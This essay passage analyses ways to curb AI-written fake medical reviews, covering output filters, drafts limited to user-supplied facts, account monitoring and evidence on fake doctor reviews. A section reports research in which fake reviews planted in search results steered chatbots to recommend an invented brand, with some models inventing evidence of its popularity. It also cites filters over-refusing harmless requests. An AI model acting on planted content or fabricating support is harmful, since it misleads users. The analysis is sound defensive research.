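A filter can also judge an answer while the model is producing it. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether an answer would be harmful from the internal activity of models that handle both images and text. With one of these models, their filter blocked 7.5% of safe answers and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. Another filter, which judged the request, missed only 0.3% of harmful answers but blocked 63% of safe ones. On harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous, Li and Zhan's filter still refused 58% or 63%, depending on the model, while competing filters refused between 71% and 100%.

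Both methods suit cases where the danger is in the answer itself. A firing current is dangerous, and Birkett's name beside his drug exposes him, whoever made the request. The invented patient's review, however, is harmful only because nobody had the experience it describes. OpenAI's scoring depends only on the prompt and the answer, so when the manager and the honest patient send the same request and get the same draft, both drafts receive the same reward.

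The method is more useful when the request contains no facts. Suppose the manager asks only for a review "from a happy patient". With hypothetical scores, an invented story about psoriasis might get 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.3 for safety, for a reward of 0.27. A draft with gaps for the user's own experience might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training would then steer the model towards the second answer without it having to decide who was asking.

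### Writing only what the user supplied

A model has several ways to help with such a request without inventing a patient.

| Approach | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Ask for the facts | "What did you go to Larkfield for, and how did it turn out?" |
| Leave blanks | "I went to Larkfield for [reason]. They gave me [treatment], and now [result]." |
| Add no experience | "I was happy with Larkfield and would give it five stars." |

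Asking for details gives an honest patient the best review, but it takes an extra step. A draft with blanks is quicker and shows what a useful review should include. The third draft is ready to post but contains very little information, and the manager could post it too.

All three let the model choose the words but require the user to supply the events. A separate program could enforce this by listing each experience in the draft and looking for its source in the conversation. If the patient typed "psoriasis 11 yrs, clear now", the program would accept "After eleven years, my psoriasis has finally gone". It would reject "It cleared in six weeks" and "The nurse put me at ease", because he mentioned neither. Developers would still have to decide whether to allow small, harmless-sounding inventions such as "I was nervous at first".

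The rule, like a law against inventing details, would help Joan Pell but not Birkett. The manager could still make up patients, but typing histories for forty reviews, at two minutes each, would take 80 minutes. That wouldn't stop a determined manager, who could also ask another chatbot for a list of imaginary medical histories first.

Honest patients would lose little if the model was open about what it was doing. Anthropic's constitution treats a watered-down answer with no explanation as a fault, so the model should say that it used only the facts it had. The constitution also criticises asking more questions than a simple task needs, though in the context of tasks a model carries out on a user's behalf. Asking one question, or offering one draft with blanks, seems reasonable.

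A rule against writing these reviews would need an exception for novelists and trainers, but a manager who wanted a fake review could claim to be either. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that made a harmful request look legitimate, such as an academic exercise. The exception would therefore be safest if the model kept the review inside a story or labelled it as training material.

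### Patterns across an account

A company that runs a hosted model can also compare a request with the rest of the account's activity. Review platforms already rely on this kind of evidence. Amazon told ABC News that outside parties can fall short in identifying fakes because they lack data that shows patterns of abuse.

The best public figures come from the FTC's complaint against Rytr, an AI writing service whose review tool the agency banned and later allowed again. After the tool appeared in April 2021, 630 subscribers each generated more than 100 reviews. Of these, 114 generated more than 1,000 and 24 generated more than 10,000, so the top 24 produced more than 240,000 in total. These counts may be higher than the number of reviews people meant to post, because one request could return three drafts.

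Heavy users were probably a small minority. Rytr earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. Even if every customer had paid $29 a month for the whole year, that revenue would have required almost 11,000 subscriptions. The 630 heavy users would be less than 6% of them, so a limit of 100 reviews would not have affected most customers.

Some accounts would have exceeded almost any limit. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of about one every 68 seconds. At that pace, a limit of 1,000 a month would have stopped the subscriber within a day. Another subscriber generated more than 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services.

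A limit on reviews of the same business would be fairer to people who review many places, but it would miss some fraud. One subscriber generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, and hundreds more for "this garage door repair company" and similar phrases. A program can't count the reviews for each business if the requests don't name one. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many AI-generated comments on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough reviews to earn an "Elite" badge. They presumably spread their reviews over many businesses.

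The number of reviews a user requests is a weak clue to fraud for medical reviews in particular, because many doctors have so few ratings that four fakes could outnumber the genuine ones. Larkfield's manager could generate four fakes in a few minutes without approaching any reasonable limit, and could split forty across several accounts.

The account's identity might reveal more than the number of reviews it generates. Another Rytr subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. A provider could check for such matches and question the subscriber as early as the first review. This would catch a manager who used the clinic's account, but not one who used a personal email address.

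Limits could also stop legitimate agencies. A marketing firm with fifty clinics as clients might translate 500 genuine reviews in a week, and a training company might need hundreds of invented ones. If the limit counted only reviews of experiences the model made up, the marketing firm could translate any number of patients' accounts. The training company and researchers such as Schäfer and colleagues would still reach the limit, but they could apply for an exemption. Anthropic already relaxes its biology safeguards for organisations it has vetted, and a university is much easier to vet than an anonymous patient.

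Monitoring reduces privacy. thezvi reports that Fable 5 came with a requirement to retain data for 30 days. If a provider kept review requests that long, it would hold the medical details of every honest patient who asked for help, and a data breach could expose far more people than Larkfield's manager could.

Keeping only a count for each business would be safer, but a record that someone drafted a review of a psychiatry clinic suggests that they were a patient there, even if the provider deletes the review. The provider could replace each business's name with a scrambled code, which would still let it count repeats, and erase the counts every month.

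An investigator can't tell a fraudster from a translator by counts alone, and would eventually need to read some of the text. A provider could wait to save text until an account passed the limit. It would lose the earliest evidence, but for someone who wanted help with a single review, it would keep only a coded name and a count of one, and would erase both at the end of the month.

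## Whether a fake review without medical details does less harm

A manager who wants only one or two fake reviews can stay under any reasonable account limit. If the provider removes medical details from its model's output, the manager can still post something like "Kind staff, and the treatment worked." That review can't reveal Martin Birkett's drug or attribute a disease to Joan Pell, so removing the details clearly protects privacy. How much it helps readers depends on how much of a fake review's influence comes from those details.

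### What the Simon Fraser study compared

The most relevant evidence is the Simon Fraser study of 35,000 Indian reviews, which Shukla, Jie Mein Goh and Laksh Agarwal published in *Internet Research* in 2026. The reviews covered specialties from family medicine to dermatology. According to Medical Economics, the researchers counted a review as fake if someone wrote it to deceive patients through impersonation.

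HealthDay (2026) reports that the fakes were positive reviews, and that the platform itself confirmed they were fake after the researchers alerted it to a security flaw that clinics had exploited. The 8,313 fakes made up 24% of the data, three times the share in Shukla's earlier dissertation, which seems to use data from the same platform. The 24% therefore probably reflects how the researchers selected the reviews rather than how common fakes were.

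In a random sample of 5,000 reviews, the fakes were longer and contained more about symptoms, diagnoses, medications and treatment. Users also gave them more "helpful" votes, and they scored higher for trustworthiness. Shukla attributes this to patients wanting to read details that other patients are reluctant to publish.

Ordinary products, which few people mind discussing with strangers, seem to show the opposite pattern. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which fake reviews described the product less well than real ones did.

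SFU News and Medical Economics give the direction of the differences between fake and genuine doctor reviews, but not their size. Shukla's dissertation gives averages for a larger set of 181,951 reviews, from which he had dropped the longest.

| Average per review | Genuine | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 112.5 | 125.5 |
| Views | 28.9 | 20.7 |
| Helpful votes | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The fakes were only 12% longer than the genuine reviews, a difference of two or three words. They received more than four times as many helpful votes, even though fewer people had viewed them. Per 100 views, a fake got about 2.7 votes and a genuine review 0.45. The gaps in length and votes were both about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped a great deal.

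### Why medical detail may not explain the votes

Clinic staff willing to post a fake review may also have been willing to vote for it, which could explain how reviews with fewer views got more votes. Shukla's dissertation lists suspicious helpful votes among the signs of fraud that other researchers look for. The votes were also very uneven, with one fake getting 151 while the average was below one.

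Staff couldn't have inflated the trustworthiness scores in this way, but language models assigned those scores. According to Medical Economics, the researchers cited marketing research in which models' answers approximated those of survey respondents, and acknowledged that models can be biased or hallucinate. A model might also score reviews higher just for being longer. Leading models missed most of the fakes in the experiment by Meng and colleagues, so a high score may be weak evidence of what a careful patient would think.

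Some evidence from human readers does support this. The people Shukla hired for his dissertation flagged genuine reviews as fake more often than they flagged actual fakes.

Even if patients found the fakes more convincing, medical detail might not be the reason. Longer reviews have room for more detail, so its effect is hard to separate from that of length. Clinic staff know the medical vocabulary and have a motive to write well. The fakes were also positive, while some genuine reviews were complaints, though probably not many, since 95% of the patients who gave a verdict in another of Shukla's datasets recommended their doctor.

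The more basic problem is that the study compares fake reviews with genuine ones. To measure a filter's effect, researchers would have to compare a fake review containing medical details with the same review after removing them.

It is also unclear from the accounts by SFU News, HealthDay and Medical Economics whether the clinics invented the details or took them from patients' charts. The flaw let people post on behalf of a patient, who could have been real. In one fake review, which Shukla quotes with the name removed, the writer names his wife and describes her knee pain. If she exists, the review may have exposed her as well as deceiving readers.

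All these fakes predate today's chatbots, which can add a medical history in seconds. Shukla told SFU News that he sees the same patterns of length and detail in reviews now, but that is only his impression.

### The case that generic fakes are weaker

Several fake reviews in Shukla's dissertation have much the same plot as the one by Larkfield's invented patient. Someone has suffered for years (sixteen with migraine, ten with neck pain, two with a fistula), other doctors have failed, and this doctor brings relief or at least hope. That story is relevant to a reader with the same complaint, while a review that mentions only friendly staff and a short wait gives them no reason to think the clinic can treat the disease.

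A detailed fake can also do more damage once someone believes it. The supposed fistula patient claimed to have improved greatly after eight months with this doctor, though other doctors had said surgery was the only treatment. A reader who needed an operation might put it off. Generic praise may lead someone to choose a mediocre clinic, but it contains no medical advice.

Unconvincing fakes may even put buyers off. The Department for Business and Trade's *Fake online reviews research* (2023) describes an experiment in which about 4,800 people in the UK each chose one of three similar products. They were 5.3% less likely to choose a product with poorly written fakes, but 3.1% more likely to choose one with well-written fakes. For products over £80, the increase from well-written fakes was 9.2%. A filter that left blanks or awkward phrases might therefore make a fake useless to the manager.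 But a model can write smooth generic praise just as easily, and the experiment didn't test whether well-written fakes need detail to persuade buyers.

### The case that generic fakes still work

A five-star review raises a clinic's average whatever the text says. In a June 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 adults, three-quarters said they wouldn't book with a physician rated below 4.0 stars, Medical Economics reports. (The survey came from rater8, a company that sells reputation management.) If a clinic has m ratings with an average of a, which is below 4, the number of five-star fakes it needs to reach 4.0 is

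n = m(4 − a)

A dermatologist with four ratings averaging 3.5 needs only two fakes. A restaurant with forty ratings and the same average needs twenty.

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes underground markets where sellers and business owners offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

Patients also respond to recommendations that have no text. Shukla's dissertation studies an Indian booking platform that suddenly began to display how many patients had recommended each doctor. The platform showed the total only for doctors with at least three recommendations and at least 70% positive verdicts. Shukla compared online bookings in the week before the change with those in the week after.

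| Doctors | Bookings per day before | Bookings per day after |
|---|---|---|
| Most recommended third of those with visible totals | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Competitors whose totals stayed hidden | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The most recommended doctors gained about 30%, while their unrated competitors lost about 15%. The least recommended third of doctors with visible totals had no measurable gain, so a few extra recommendations may not help every clinic. But a doctor with two recommendations could pass the threshold with one generic fake. Most of the recommendations were presumably genuine, so the study doesn't measure the effect of fakes directly, but it suggests that recommendations can attract patients to a clinic without including a story.

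Akesson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 10,000 UK adults that separated the effect of star ratings from that of review text. Each person chose from five products of the same type and price, such as cordless vacuum cleaners, and had a chance of winning the one they chose. The consumer group Which? had tested the products and labelled one "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see the label.

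When the page contained no fake reviews, about 10.5% of people chose the bad product. Inflating its rating to 4.8 stars, which also moved it up the search page, added 5.8 percentage points. Replacing its written reviews with exaggerated praise added about 6 more. So roughly half the increase came from the higher rating and better position, which a filter that only edits text wouldn't change.

The written praise didn't have to be very good. Another group saw fakes that included reviews of a face cream and admissions that the seller had offered a reward, and these had a similar effect on what people chose. This seems to conflict with the government experiment, in which bad fakes reduced sales. The results may differ because Akesson and colleagues had also inflated the star ratings. *Estimating the Impact and Prevalence of Fake Online Reviews* explains that the government's researchers held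 them constant. High ratings may have stopped people from reading closely. Both experiments used consumer products, and patients may read reviews of a surgeon more carefully than reviews of a dash-cam.

A manager can also type medical details back into the draft in a few seconds, so a filter would slow him down less than a refusal would. The filter would mainly hinder people who post in bulk.

### Fake reviews that chatbots read

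AI systems now read reviews too. A chatbot with web search can read pages about local clinics and recommend one. In March 2026, China's state broadcaster exposed companies that could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours by planting fake reviews online. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) set out to measure how easily this works.

Researchers saved ten search results for each of 225 products and services. In the top three results, they replaced the main brand with a made-up one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They asked 12 models for recommendations based on these pages. The models recommended the made-up brand 43% of the time on average, with a range from 13% to 74%.

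When the researchers changed only the first result, the most vulnerable models recommended the fake 27% of the time. When they made the same change further down the list, it worked only 1% to 4% of the time.

The models did worst where they had little reliable knowledge of real brands. They recommended the fake 82% of the time for restaurants and 61% for local personal services, compared with 23% for phones and computers. The test didn't include clinics, but a small-town skin clinic is probably more like a local personal service than a well-known phone brand.

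This experiment can't show whether a generic fake would work as well as a detailed one, because the altered pages kept whatever detail they already had. Luo and Chen also tried adding one promotional paragraph to an otherwise unchanged page. This more closely resembles a fake review among genuine ones, and it was the least effective of their three methods on average.

A generic fake review might gain details when a chatbot passes it on. Models that recommended a made-up brand often invented evidence of its popularity. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did this for a screen protector, making claims that appeared nowhere in the altered pages, such as that technical communities frequently recommended it. A chatbot that read "the treatment worked" could similarly tell a patient that Larkfield is popular with people who have psoriasis.

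When the researchers told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands, the rate of fake recommendations rose by 10.5 percentage points on average, possibly because the models focused more on the fake. Moving professionally edited pages above those written by users reduced the rate, but only from 50% to 42% in the six open-weight models they tested.

Chatbots already repeat promotional material about health. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes research in which six chatbots answered common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, and directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A clinic can publish such material openly, so it may not need fake reviews to influence a chatbot.

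### The effect on honest patients

Shukla advises patients to be cautious of reviews with unusually detailed medical information, according to SFU News. The advice is reasonable, but honest patients sometimes write detailed reviews too. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 reviews are fake, as in his dissertation, and assume for illustration that 40% of the fake reviews and 10% of the genuine ones contain a detailed medical history. Then 32 fake reviews and 92 genuine ones would be detailed, and a reader who dismissed them all would be wrong roughly three-quarters of the time.

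A filter could make detailed reviews even less reliable. If it removed the details from half of those 92 genuine reviews, while dishonest managers typed the details back into their fakes, 46 detailed genuine reviews would remain beside 32 fakes. The share of detailed reviews that were fake would rise from 26% to 41%, and readers would have more reason to distrust an honest patient who described his psoriasis.

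Fake reviews also do harm by making people distrust reviews. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, distinguishes the harm of misleading shoppers about a product from the harm of making them doubt ratings in general. In its simulations, most of the loss to consumers came from misinformation that led to worse purchases. Distrust could account for more of the harm with doctors, who have so few reviews that a patient who ignores one may have no others to read.

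Honest written reviews are already scarce. In a field experiment for his dissertation, Shukla analysed about 2.5 million emails that asked patients for feedback. About 7% led to a recommendation for or against the doctor, and only 1% to a written review. Small changes in the request affected the response. For example, an appeal to altruism reduced the share of patients who wrote a review from about 1.2% to 0.9%. A chatbot that returned a vaguer draft than the patient wanted might also discourage people, although the experiment tested emails, not writing tools.

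In the same experiment, patients were more willing to reveal their identity when the form offered anonymity at the beginning instead of the end. If people share more when they feel in control, a filter that lets patients choose which details to blur might lose fewer useful reviews than one that removes details automatically.

### A randomised experiment

Researchers could adapt Akesson and colleagues' design. Participants would choose from five fictional dermatology clinics, each with a hidden quality score, and receive a larger payment for choosing a better one. This would give them a reason to read carefully without sending anyone to a bad clinic. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups, which would differ only in what they saw about the worst clinic.

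| Group | Fake ratings and reviews of the worst clinic |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Ten five-star ratings without text |
| 3 | Ten five-star reviews with short generic praise |
| 4 | Ten five-star reviews with longer generic praise about parking, staff and decor |
| 5 | Ten five-star reviews with symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, as long as those in group 4 |

Comparing groups 4 and 5 would separate the effect of medical detail from that of length, which the Simon Fraser study couldn't do. Comparing groups 2 and 3 would measure the effect of adding short generic praise to a star rating. The researchers should use many versions of each review, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good story. They should also ask participants beforehand whether they have a skin condition.

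Let p₁, p₃ and p₅ be the shares of people in groups 1, 3 and 5 who choose the worst clinic. If a filter turns detailed fakes into short generic ones, the proportion of their effect that it removes is

R = (p₅ − p₃)/(p₅ − p₁)

Suppose the shares are 10%, 19% and 22%. Then R = 3/12, or 25%. Generic fakes would have three-quarters of the effect of detailed ones, and if each fake added the same amount, a manager could get the same effect by posting four generic fakes instead of three detailed ones. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 2,800 people per group, or 14,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 19% and 22%.

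The experiment should also measure how much honest patients lose when genuine reviews omit medical details. Half of each group could see the genuine reviews in full, and the other half could see them without medical details. If removing the details made people much less likely to find the best clinic, that loss could outweigh the benefit of weaker fake reviews. The loss would probably be greatest for participants whose own condition appeared in the reviews.

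A smaller test could measure how often people restore the details. Researchers could give volunteers a filtered draft, promise a bonus for the most persuasive finished review, and count how many add a diagnosis. They could also give the five sets of reviews to chatbots and compare the chatbots' recommendations with people's choices.

A booking platform could run a more realistic test without publishing fake reviews. For a month, it could show a random half of its visitors genuine reviews with the medical details hidden, then compare which doctors the two halves booked and how satisfied they were afterwards.
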